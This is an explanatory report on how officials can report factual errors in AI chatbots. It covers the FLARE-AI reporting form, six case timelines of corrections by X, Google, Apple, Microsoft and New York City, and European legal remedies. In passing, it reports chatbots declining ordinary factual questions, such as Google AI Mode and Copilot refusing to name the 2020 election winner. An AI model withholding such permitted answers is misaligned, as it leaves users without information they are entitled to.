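OpenAI's contact with election officials in the United States is about cyber defence. Through the two national associations of state election officials, it has arranged briefings on what the latest models can do in cyber attack and defence, and it has offered state election authorities free access to models that help them find weaknesses in their systems. Neither OpenAI's election statement nor Bernard's comparison mentions a way for those officials to report a wrong answer. Still, a state election director who has attended a briefing may know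 someone at OpenAI who can forward the clerk's report. If the wrong date comes from the Democracy Works data that ChatGPT now uses, the clerk should contact Democracy Works as well.

Press offices serve journalists and have no particular obligation to answer a clerk. But they do respond to publicity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all replied when NPR covered IFPG's test of voting answers in October.

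### What 12 reporting systems have in common

The FLARE-AI study helps explain why a report can reach a company and still be hard to act on. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults. OpenAI runs two of them, and Anthropic and Google run one each. The others belong to security organizations, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and to groups that collect reports of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database.

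Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems allow anonymous submissions: those of Anthropic, the AI Incident Database and CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The number of required fields ranges from 4 on OpenAI's bug bounty form to as many as 20 on CISA's, and the total including optional fields ranges from 7 to 53.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. From the comparison and these conversations, Longpre and colleagues identify five problems:

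- People can't find the right channel. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes.
- Each system accepts different kinds of fault and sorts them into different categories.
- Forms often leave out details that developers need.
- Reports tend to stay with whoever receives them. There is little evidence that developers publish them or share them with competitors.
- Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence.

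Unlike the last problem, the fourth affects a registration deadline. Five of the six models ISD tested gave an outdated Arizona signature deadline. To get it corrected, an official would have had to find each company's channel and report the same error there.

A clerk can do most about the third problem. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. The name alone isn't enough, because a company may offer one model through its website, through an API and inside other companies' products. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has gone public or is about to, since that affects how quickly they should act, but only CERT and Google ask about this.

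Companies want detailed reports so that they can reproduce a fault, but researchers warned that long forms discourage people from reporting at all.

### How FLARE-AI works

The team built the FLARE-AI form, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, in response. A flaw report documents a fault in an AI system and is sent to someone who can fix it or pass the report on. The form draws on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues for three changes: a standard format for flaw reports, with rules of conduct for researchers; company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action; and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone they concern.

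FLARE-AI provides the first of these and a start on the third. The second depends on the companies, and it may matter most to the clerk, because even with a better form, OpenAI doesn't have to treat a wrong deadline as something to fix.

The form has eight steps. The first consists of three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm, for example to people, property or rights?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
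3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops and they get directions to the proper authorities. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which later questions appear. Maria's report would presumably be a hazard, because she called in time to register and a person can get a wrong date from a chatbot without bad intent. If she had missed the deadline, it would be a real-world incident.

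In the second step, the reporter identifies the system and can give contact details. In later steps, they select the effects, write a description and provide evidence. The effects come before the description because people in the consultation wanted their choice of effects to guide what they wrote.

A full report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the date and time. Reporters can choose "unknown" where they lack technical knowledge, which is better than a guess that could send an engineer to the wrong model.

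In the last step, the reporter can download the report as JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read and sort. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links between items, such as from a model's name to its developer's documentation. The reporter can send the file personally or submit it through FLARE-AI, which suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw. The reporter can choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. One submission then goes to every recipient the reporter chose, through a direct software connection or by email. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

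This would save the Arizona official from filling in five forms. But it has clear limits for anyone who wants a fact corrected:

- The 49 experts came from AI companies, security groups, universities and similar bodies. None represented an election office or a medical society.
- Longpre and colleagues describe no way for officials to prove that they are responsible for the fact in question.
- Some academics asked for a field for the behaviour the reporter expected. The sample report in the paper doesn't have one, so the correct answer may have to go in the description.
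- The form doesn't format reports for regulators, though some recipients may forward them.

It is also too early to know whether FLARE-AI leads to more corrections. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found, which led the team to clarify confusing terms and add missing options. Several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it. The paper gives no count of reports sent or flaws fixed, and leaves FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and triage (the sorting of reports by validity, severity and urgency) to future research.

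### A sample report

Here is how the clerk might report Maria's wrong answer, using FLARE-AI's questions and a few other fields. ExampleChat is an invented product. "Often missing" marks details that developers say they lack.

| Field | Clerk's entry |
|---|---|
| Has it already caused harm? | No. The voter called us in time. |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
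| Reporter (required) | Harrison County Clerk's office, with a named employee, an official email address and a direct phone number |
| System (required) | ExampleChat |
| Version (often missing) | Example 4.1, as shown in the menu above the chat |
| Access route (often missing) | Free Android app, signed in, web search on |
| Location (often missing) | Harrison County, with the state's full name. The phone's location setting was on. |
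| Type of flaw (required) | Misinformation |
| Impact (required) | Civil liberties. An eligible voter may not register. |
| Date and time (required) | 14 October 2026, 18:40 Central Time. We repeated the test on 15 October from 09:00 to 12:00. |
| Description (required) | Urgent until 19 October. ExampleChat gives the registration deadline as 4 October. The correct answer is 19 October; the clerk must have the form by then, and a postmark doesn't count. The legislature changed the rule last year. This office confirmed the date on 15 October. |
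| Steps to reproduce | Start a new conversation with memory off and ask: "What is the deadline to register to vote in Harrison County?" |
| Frequency | 3 of 50 runs gave 4 October. Another 31 gave 19 October but left out the rule about receipt. |
| Evidence | Text and links of all 50 answers, screenshots of the 3 wrong ones, and the new law. All 3 link to the same newspaper guide from 2024. |
| Conversation | Shared link to the voter's chat, with her permission |
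| People affected | Unregistered voters in this county, and probably across the state, since the deadline is statewide |
| Severity | High for each voter affected, moderate for society as a whole |
| Public disclosure | Not yet. We will post a warning on our website on 16 October. |

The location is essential here because Maria didn't name her state. The version helps the developer check whether it has already replaced the model, and the access route narrows the search for the cause.

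The evidence also helps the deployer look for the cause. Three wrong answers that include the same link suggest that the error comes from an old page rather than the training cutoff, though the clerk should describe this only as a suspicion.

"Urgent until 19 October" goes at the start of the description because the kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues compared across forms don't include a date by which the reporter needs a fix. Security teams can often judge urgency from the severity of a flaw, but an election error has to be corrected by a fixed date, and a correction on 20 October would not help Maria.

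The clerk should report the 31 incomplete answers separately from the wrong date. If one report covers both, an employee may correct the date and close the case without fixing the incomplete answers, and Maria could still post her form too late.

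## How long corrections have taken

If the clerk sends the report about Maria's deadline on 15 October, the company has four days to correct the error in time to help her. In the fastest of six documented cases, Google restored a correct answer within a day. The social media platform X took up to ten days to correct its chatbot. Apple took about five weeks to switch off a faulty feature, and New York City kept a chatbot with known legal errors online for almost two years. Nobody seems to have shown that a deployer permanently fixed any of the six errors.

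### Four clocks

A correction has several stages, and a company can be quick at one and slow at another. Four intervals are worth timing separately:

- **Error to first report:** from the first wrong answer until someone tells the deployer.
- **Report to acknowledgement:** from the first report until the deployer replies that it has seen the problem. An automatic receipt doesn't count.
- **Time to mitigation:** from the first report until the wrong answer stops appearing for the reported question.
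- **Time to durable fix:** from the first report until the right answer appears across phrasings, languages and products, and stays.

The last three all start at the first report, so they overlap and nobody should add them together.

Suppose an employee answers the clerk on 16 October, the app stops giving the wrong date in English on the 18th, and the Spanish answer is corrected in January. Acknowledgement took one day, mitigation three days and the durable fix about three months. The total time the error was live is unknown, because the app may have given the old date to other voters ever since the legislature changed the law. A voter who asks in English on the 18th can still hand in the form on time, but the Spanish answer stays unreliable until long after the election.

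A deployer can mitigate an error without correcting it by suppressing the answer, which means patching the system so that it stops answering certain questions. If an app that gave voters a wrong date starts to reply "please contact your election office", mitigation is complete. Any further delay still counts toward the time to correction, because the app doesn't give the right date.

Here are the times for the six cases, as far as anyone has published them:

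| Case | Error to first report | Report to acknowledgement | Time to mitigation | Time to durable fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, ballot deadlines, 2024 | Unknown, under 10 days | Unknown | At most 10 days | Unknown |
| Google AI Overviews, liver tests, 2025–26 | Unknown | Unknown | 5 to 8 months, but at most 9 days from the first press report | Not reached by 29 January 2026 |
| Apple, news summaries, 2024–25 | A few days at most | Unknown, no comment at first | About 5 weeks | Not reached by mid-January 2025, when Apple switched the feature off |
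| New York City's business chatbot, 2024–26 | Under 6 months | A few days | Unknown | Not reached in 22 months, when the mayor announced its closure |
| Bing Chat, election answers, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | More than a month | Unknown |
| Google AI Mode, 2020 election, 2026 | Unknown | About 13½ hours | At most 19 hours | Unknown |

Many of these figures are limits on how long a correction took, because companies seldom publish when they made a change. An outsider who sees the wrong answer on Monday and the right one on Friday knows only that the fix came between those two observations.

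### Grok and the ballot deadlines

President Joe Biden ended his re-election campaign on 21 July 2024. Within hours Grok, X's chatbot, produced a post saying that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which suggested that Kamala Harris couldn't replace him on the ballot there. The claim was false for all nine, according to a letter to Elon Musk published by the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024). Pennsylvania, for example, had until 27 August to send counties the candidates' names (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk*, 2024).

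Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it came with a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. But people copied the claim into other posts, which reached millions and couldn't be removed by correcting Grok.

Grok kept giving the false answer until 31 July. By then the facts were easy to find. Quartz cites a Reuters report that no state's deadline had passed as of 30 July. X also seems to have known about the error for some of that time. In the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024), officials complain that X delayed the correction for ten days "even after it learned" that the information was false. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, described X's response as a "shoulder shrug", according to Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024). Both remarks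 suggest that officials had contacted X privately, but nobody has published the date. Mitigation could have taken anywhere from one day, if they contacted X on 30 July, to ten days, if they did so on the first day.

The open letter from Simon and the chief election officials of Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington followed on 5 August, five days after the correction. It therefore could not have caused the correction, though it often gets the credit. To guard against further errors, the officials asked X to send anyone with a question about American elections to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, as ChatGPT already did. The request was urgent in Washington, which held its primary the next day (Axios, *Washington and other states ask Musk to curb election misinformation on X*, 2024).

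*5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* (Fernando, 2024) reported that X didn't respond when the Associated Press asked for comment. On 21 August, 16 days after the letter, X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada told Simon's office that Grok would now direct people to Vote.gov. On 26 August, *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reported that a new line before Grok's answers to election questions recommended the site for accurate and up-to-date information.

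The state officials had asked for a link to CanIVote.org, which their own association runs, but they got one to Vote.gov, which the federal government runs. They didn't object, and called both sites trustworthy. But a link above an answer doesn't correct it, and a subscriber in a hurry could still skip the link.

It is now impossible to tell whether Grok's correction lasted. Nobody seems to have published a series of tests after 31 July, and once 27 August had passed, the statement that Pennsylvania's deadline was over became more or less true. Many election errors expire in this way, leaving the deployer with nothing to correct if it waits long enough.

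### Google's liver test summaries

The complaint about Google's blood test ranges took much longer to resolve, and that kind of error doesn't stop mattering after a set date. In early 2025 the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, noticed the summary that Google's AI Overviews gave for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, the charity objected that this first summary was accurate only for adult men and drew on three American pages and one Indian one. The charity warned that the numbers could differ from British norms by up to a factor of ten.

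The charity's larger worry was that a reassuring summary could lead patients to skip a follow-up appointment, since some people with serious liver disease have normal results. A fifth of people whose results fall outside the range have a healthy liver, and they may worry unnecessarily.

The Patient Information Forum is a British membership body for people who produce health information. In March 2025 it brought together 70 health organisations, including parts of the NHS, at an online meeting and compiled their examples into a dossier. The forum's accounts differ on when Google received the dossier. *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* (Randall, 2026), by the forum's director, gives May 2025, while the forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* gives July. The forum also shared the dossier with the technology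 minister at the time and with Ofcom, the communications regulator.

According to Randall, Google removed potentially dangerous content only after the Guardian ran an investigation based on the charities' evidence. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the first press report to 2 January 2026. By 11 January, Google had removed the summaries for the search about liver blood tests and for the same question about "liver function tests", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns*. Two days later, Gizmodo found ordinary search excerpts in their place.

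The removal was narrow at first. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that typing "lft reference range", using the abbreviation for liver function test, still produced a summary. Google said it was reviewing those examples. Attack of the Fanboy reports that they also seem to have disappeared within hours of the Guardian's follow-up story. Google probably just blocked a second list of phrases. On 29 January the British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the changes but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading summary. It didn't give a new example, so the warning is evidence only that the charity wasn't satisfied.

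Google never conceded that the liver summaries were wrong. It doesn't comment on individual removals, and it said its clinicians had found that the information "was not inaccurate" in many instances. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* also reports the defence that many of the Guardian's examples were partial, which made it hard for Google to judge the full summary. The clerk's saved answers would address that objection.

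The same newspaper investigation led to quite different results for different illnesses. One summary had wrongly described the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. When Tom's Guide repeated the search, Google still showed a summary, but it now distinguished between the two cancers, so at least for that search the error had been corrected rather than suppressed.

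Google defended an AI summary that advised pancreatic cancer patients to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and said it could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Many of these patients need to gain or maintain weight to be fit for treatment. Google replied that the summary accurately cited reputable sources, including Johns Hopkins University, and that the right diet depends on the patient. Google and the specialists could both be right, because an American hospital's page may suit some patients while a summary that turns it into general advice may harm others.

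One charity in the dossier, the MS Society, didn't rely on Google to correct an error. It found a summary that treated two separate diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, primary progressive and secondary progressive, as successive stages of one illness. The charity published a web page that answered the exact question, and the summary then became accurate. This happened before the coalition finished its dossier in May 2025, at least seven months before Google acted on the liver summaries. However, the charity caught the error only by chance, and the coalition doubts that charities have the resources to keep finding and correcting errors this way.

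### Apple's news notifications

Google could remove the summary for one search and leave the rest, but Apple faced a complaint about a feature that wrote a new summary each time and had no searches to block. The feature was part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, and condensed several notifications into a line or two. On 21 November 2024, it combined three New York Times alerts into a summary that led some readers to think Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, had been arrested, when the article was about an arrest warrant.

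Apple's feature for summarising alerts reached Britain on 11 December, according to Cult of Mac. That week, one of its summaries of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple within days.

The BBC had an unusually strong case in its complaint to Apple, because it only had to show what it had published. An election office has to show that its date is the legal one, and a medical society has to defend its reading of the evidence. Apple still declined to comment on the BBC's complaint at first, according to Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*.

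The errors continued. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists an alert that named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and another that falsely said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. In mid-January Apple turned off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. Willison's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* has an update on Apple's plans dated 16 January, which puts the decision about five weeks after the complaint and eight weeks after the Netanyahu summary.

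The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that even then the change came first in a test version of the next iPhone software. People with the ordinary version had to wait longer. The test version also put the remaining summaries in italics and warned that they might contain mistakes. Willison understands that the summaries came from a small model on the phone itself. If so, that may explain part of the delay, since a company can change a web service in minutes, but a change to phone software usually waits for a release.

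Apple's remedy was slow, and it stopped all news summaries, accurate and false. TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* reports that the other two headlines in the alert that started the complaint, on Syria and South Korea, were correct.

### Two complaints that changed little

New York's city government, which was both the deployer and the authority, launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit news site, reported that the chatbot's answers would lead businesses to break the law. According to the chatbot, for instance, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash.

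Mayor Eric Adams admitted within days that some answers were wrong. The city strengthened its warnings but left the chatbot online. It was still there 22 months later, in January 2026, when Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it, partly to save money. Lack of knowledge or control can't explain the delay, because the city wrote some of the laws in question, employed the lawyers who knew them and owned the web page. It could have blocked questions about tips, or removed the whole chatbot, in an afternoon.

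Microsoft's Bing Chat, since renamed Copilot, is the only case where the people who complained ran a planned retest. In the autumn of 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European research nonprofits, asked it about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. Roughly a third of its answers contained factual errors. The nonprofits told Microsoft, which promised to address the problems. A month later they sampled its answers again and found that little had changed.

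This is weaker evidence about speed than it looks, because a retest after one month can't show what Microsoft did later. But it shows why acknowledgements should be timed separately from corrections. If the researchers had stopped checking once Microsoft made its promise, they could have recorded the complaint as a success.

By 2024, Microsoft's Copilot would no longer name the winner of the 2020 American presidential election, and neither would Google's Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots*. Both companies withheld election results in general, including correct ones.

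### Google AI Mode and the 2020 election

Two years later the same missing answer caused a scandal, and Google restored it within a day. *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) gives the timeline. At 11:31 pm Eastern Time on Tuesday 27 October 2026, a week before the midterms, a user of the social network Bluesky posted a screenshot in which AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search, hadn't answered whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. Minutes later the user posted a second screenshot, in which AI Mode didn't name the winner of the 2020 presidential election.

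Other people soon got the same result. Katz (2026) reports in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that AI Mode referred them to the National Archives or the Federal Election Commission, while Google's Gemini app named Biden and gave the electoral vote as 306 to 232. AI Mode did name the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections, both of which Donald Trump won. Since Trump still disputes the 2020 result, many people suspected that Google had withheld the answer on purpose.

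Google's news account replied to the second screenshot shortly after 1 pm on Wednesday, about 13½ hours after it was posted. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI declines to say who won 2020 presidential election* reports that the account thanked the user, admitted that the AI's answer "isn't the most helpful response on Search" and said the company was working on it. The article, stamped 5:08 pm, describes the fault as still present. When Molloy tried again at 6:35 pm, AI Mode named Biden. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* reports that it did so again the next morning, when Bickerton (2026) tried it.

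No election office had to file anything. A stranger's post served as the first report, and the company happened to be watching.

Google blamed a "technical gap". Its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. The gap affected answers about 2020 and about the 2022 Senate races. Murkowski last ran in 2022, so the explanation fits the first screenshot as well as the second. Molloy guesses that the check failed and the system then sent people elsewhere instead of answering.

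The explanation leaves out the role of location. Reporters who connected through Canada, France, Taiwan or Russia got a direct answer, as did a Fast Company writer in Britain until she switched her connection to the United States. There could still be an innocent reason, such as Google running the election check only for American users. But nobody outside the company can confirm that, and the quick correction doesn't settle it, because a company can reverse a deliberate choice as fast as it can fix an error.

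Whether Google has fixed the errors for good is also uncertain. Google said it was still working on the 2022 Senate races, and nobody seems to have published a retest of those. Molloy's few dozen questions on Wednesday and Bickerton's check on Thursday cover less than two days.

### What seems to predict speed

Six cases are too few for statistics, but they are enough to sink some simple explanations.

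Press attention is the factor with the best evidence, which comes from the liver-test case. Google made no visible change to its summaries about liver tests in the months when it had only the charities' dossier, but removed them within nine days of the first newspaper report. The error and most of the evidence did not change in that time. Coincidence is possible but unlikely, and Randall, who had dealt with Google throughout, believes the press made the difference. Publicity alone isn't enough, however. Apple took five weeks to act despite bad headlines from the first week, and New York's chatbot stayed up for almost two years after the coverage.

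These cases don't establish that a nearby election speeds up corrections. In the two American cases, Google fixed AI Mode in less than a day, six days before the midterms, while X took up to ten days, 15 weeks before the presidential election. But researchers who complained to Microsoft around the time of three elections saw little improvement, and X replied to the secretaries' letter two weeks after Washington's primary. AI Mode's error also received so much publicity that the election's separate effect can't be measured.

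Whether legal risk speeds up corrections is harder to test, because none of the six deployers seems to have acted under an order from a court or regulator, and an actual order may work quite differently from a vague risk of one. The deployers did not act quickly even where the risk looked high. Apple's feature attached the BBC's name to false claims about living people, and New York's chatbot gave advice that conflicted with the city's own laws. Ofcom had a copy of the charities' dossier for months before anything changed.

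How easy it is to suppress an error explains which fix companies choose better than it explains when they act. Apple switched off a category, Google removed summaries, and X put a link above Grok's answers, all of which are simpler than making a model answer correctly every time. But New York had the easiest way to suppress errors and didn't use it, and the fastest repair made a system that had given no answer give a correct one.

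Speed may also depend on whether the deployer accepts that the answer is wrong. Nobody at Google disputes who won in 2020, and its Gemini app already had the answer. Google's clinicians disputed many of the health examples. New York is an exception, since its mayor admitted the errors but kept the chatbot. Corrections are therefore probably fastest when nobody in the company contests the fact, engineers can make the change at once, and the error causes enough embarrassment that someone asks for the change. This explanation fits the six cases partly because it is based on them, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

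Maria's deadline has the first ingredient, because the new law settles the date. It may have the second, if the newspaper's old guide is the cause, but it lacks the third. She would get the right date with three days to spare if the correction took as long as AI Mode's did, but on 25 October if it took the longest that X's could have taken. The clerk should warn voters without waiting for a reply. A notice on the county's website and a call to the local paper on the day of the report would reach some of them even if the company does nothing, and the paper can correct its guide at the same time.

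### Complaints nobody hears about

All six cases became public through outsiders: journalists, a broadcaster, researchers, public officials or, for AI Mode, a Bluesky user with two screenshots. An office that presses the thumbs-down button and hears nothing has little reason to announce it, so the published record probably makes companies look faster than they are. There is also some bias in the other direction, since a company may quietly fix an error an hour after a private report and never mention it. There is no good way to tell how common either kind of case is, but most reporting routes come with no promise of a reply, which suggests that many reports fail without becoming public.

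The charities' dossier is a rare record of complaints compiled before anyone knew which would succeed. Its appendix has examples from 11 organizations. Google removed the summaries that the British Liver Trust had complained about and defended the advice that worried Pancreatic Cancer UK. The MS Society corrected its own example. The other eight have no published outcome that is easy to find, though Google may have corrected some of them since. One is a claim that the Lullaby Trust, a charity for safer infant sleep, had worked with a company on a baby bed, which the charity denies. The January headlines reported a success but left out most of the complaints in the dossier.

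Even the dossier covers only errors that someone noticed and recorded. The British Liver Trust reports that 49% of the forum members surveyed had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews.

Deployers could fill this gap, because they hold the dates of the reports and the changes. After a hearing in March 2026, a committee of the British Parliament asked Google for further information. The reply, Google (2026), has a section labelled as figures and analysis on misinformation. It gives benchmark scores, such as Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% on a test of factual questions, but no number of reported errors and no correction times. A benchmark measures how often a model is right on a fixed set of questions, so it can't show how long a wrong answer persists after a charity reports it.

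The same letter links to Google's quarterly reports on the influence operations it has disrupted, so the company does regularly publish counts of its work against some kinds of falsehood. The closest figure to a correction time that any deployer has published is OpenAI's average time for privacy requests, which probably reflects mostly requests about account details.

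## What the law allows regulators and individuals to demand

No law seems to let Maria's clerk order an AI company to correct a registration deadline. The strongest legal powers protect people and businesses from false statements about themselves, so they don't cover a deadline. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer can invoke European privacy law, ask a German court for an injunction or sue for damages in the United States. But he may wait months, since the fastest court order against a particular falsehood, from Munich, came almost four months after the first formal complaint.

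### The European right to accurate data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable living person. Article 5 requires organisations to keep this data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The organisation has one month to respond to a request, or three if the case is complex. If it refuses, the person can complain to a national data protection authority, which can order a correction and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

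In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date. That is consistent with how models work, since their weights contain no entry for anyone's birthday.

A month later, a joint task force of European data protection authorities rejected this kind of excuse. It concluded that technical impossibility doesn't release a company from the GDPR, and that a warning about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy the accuracy rule. In July 2024 Hamburg's authority argued that a language model's weights don't store personal data, so nobody can use the GDPR to demand a change to them. But it held that people keep their rights over what the product writes about them. The two positions conflict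 less than they seem to, because a deployer can change an answer without changing the weights.

Blocking may be enough for some errors, because Article 5 allows erasure as well as rectification. A man falsely accused of murder gets most of what he needs if the accusation stops appearing. Blocking is less useful to someone who wants ChatGPT to give their correct birthday.

California has a weaker version of the same right. Residents can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal information, and the company has 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. Since 2025 the state's definition of personal information has included information held in AI systems that can output it. A resident whose request fails can complain to the state but generally can't sue.

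### Complaints without decisions

The best-known complaint under the GDPR's accuracy rule concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT invented a story in which he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. On 20 March, noyb (2025) filed the complaint for him with the regulator in Norway, where the GDPR also applies.

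The evidence is limited to a single screenshot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that the site tried ChatGPT and four other chatbots but didn't reproduce the story. The privacy group told the site that ChatGPT's memory was off and that other accounts had produced similar answers, but it didn't share proof or the rest of the conversation. Holmen had asked about his brother in the same chat, so earlier messages may have influenced the answer.

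By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT no longer gave the false story, which noyb attributed to the chatbot's new internet access, according to heise online. A product update had therefore stopped the most serious of these errors before any regulator looked at it. The group complained anyway, partly because the false claim might still be in the model.

No decision in Holmen's case seems to be public. Austria's regulator passed the birthday complaint to Ireland's, which was still handling it in March 2025. A third complaint about ChatGPT, in Poland, had by then been under investigation for 18 months without a decision, since September 2023, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations* (2025). Companies have one month to answer under the same system.

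Complaints against OpenAI end up in Ireland because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company processes data across Europe, the regulator in the country of its main European office takes the lead, and OpenAI's main European office is in Dublin. The complaint filed on Holmen's behalf names the American company instead of its Irish subsidiary, presumably to keep the case in Norway. The GDPR has an exception for matters that substantially affect people in only one country, which might cover a false story about one Norwegian, but the lead regulator can still choose to take the case over.

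### Italy's order and its annulled fine

Italy moved faster because it acted before Ireland's regulator took the lead in supervising OpenAI. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and set conditions. OpenAI had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, ask it to correct false information about them, or to erase that information if correction was technically impossible. When ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, people could request erasure, but OpenAI maintained that it couldn't yet correct false information.

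An Italian regulator made what may be the most effective legal demand on a chatbot company over false answers. OpenAI's access to the Italian market depended on letting people in Italy ask it to erase false information about them, and the company allowed this within about a month. The regulator didn't have to prove that any particular answer was wrong.

The fine that followed achieved much less. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, lists five grounds, none of them about the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers: OpenAI hadn't reported the breach to the Garante, had no proven legal basis for training on personal data, explained too little to users, didn't check their ages and hadn't run an earlier campaign.

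The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. OpenAI's Irish office had gained formal recognition on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was open, and the judge held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland at that point. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge found no legal basis for treating them differently. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the rules, so the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as overturning the substance of the decision.

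National regulators keep one fast power. According to the judgment, any of them can adopt provisional measures if people's rights need urgent protection. These last at most three months, which would be long enough to stop a false accusation during a court case, although nobody seems to have used the power for an AI's factual error.

### A German injunction against Google

German courts offer a quicker route for people and companies whose reputations suffer. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme. Google's AI Overview replied that the publisher was known for disreputable practices, and went on to describe subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never took place. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) sets out what followed:

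- On 2 February the publisher's lawyers sent Google a formal warning. Google's complaints address replied the same day that it couldn't process the complaint and referred them to an online form, which they then used.
- On 10 February the same kind of search still returned similar claims.
- On 24 February Google asked for more information.
- On 28 May, 115 days after the warning, the court issued an injunction.

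Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the listed claims about the publisher or its subsidiary, and its managers could in principle go to jail.

Google argued that it was only passing on what other websites had written. The court disagreed, because some claims did not appear on any page the Overview cited. This also meant the publisher had nobody else to sue. Google's label for AI-generated content didn't protect it either. The judges compared the Overview to a newspaper headline, whose author is liable even if the article below corrects it.

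The court's reasoning matters for any company whose AI writes its own answers. EU law protects services that only store what others post, but the court held that Google couldn't claim that protection for text its own system generated. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*), and a higher court may disagree.

An injunction like this forbids a false statement without requiring a correction, so Google could comply by showing no Overview at all for the publisher's name. The claimants also needed a reputation to defend, whereas an election office trying to correct a deadline has none at stake. A Frankfurt case from September 2025 comes a little closer to an expert body correcting a fact. Doctors sued Google under competition law over an AI Overview about a surgical procedure, and the court accepted that Google could in principle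 be liable for false medical statements. But it found that this Overview wasn't false when read as a whole, and dismissed the claim.

### Platform rules in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online services, comes closer to what an election office needs because it isn't limited to errors about people. The largest platforms and search engines must assess how their services could harm elections, public health and fundamental rights, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it does too little.

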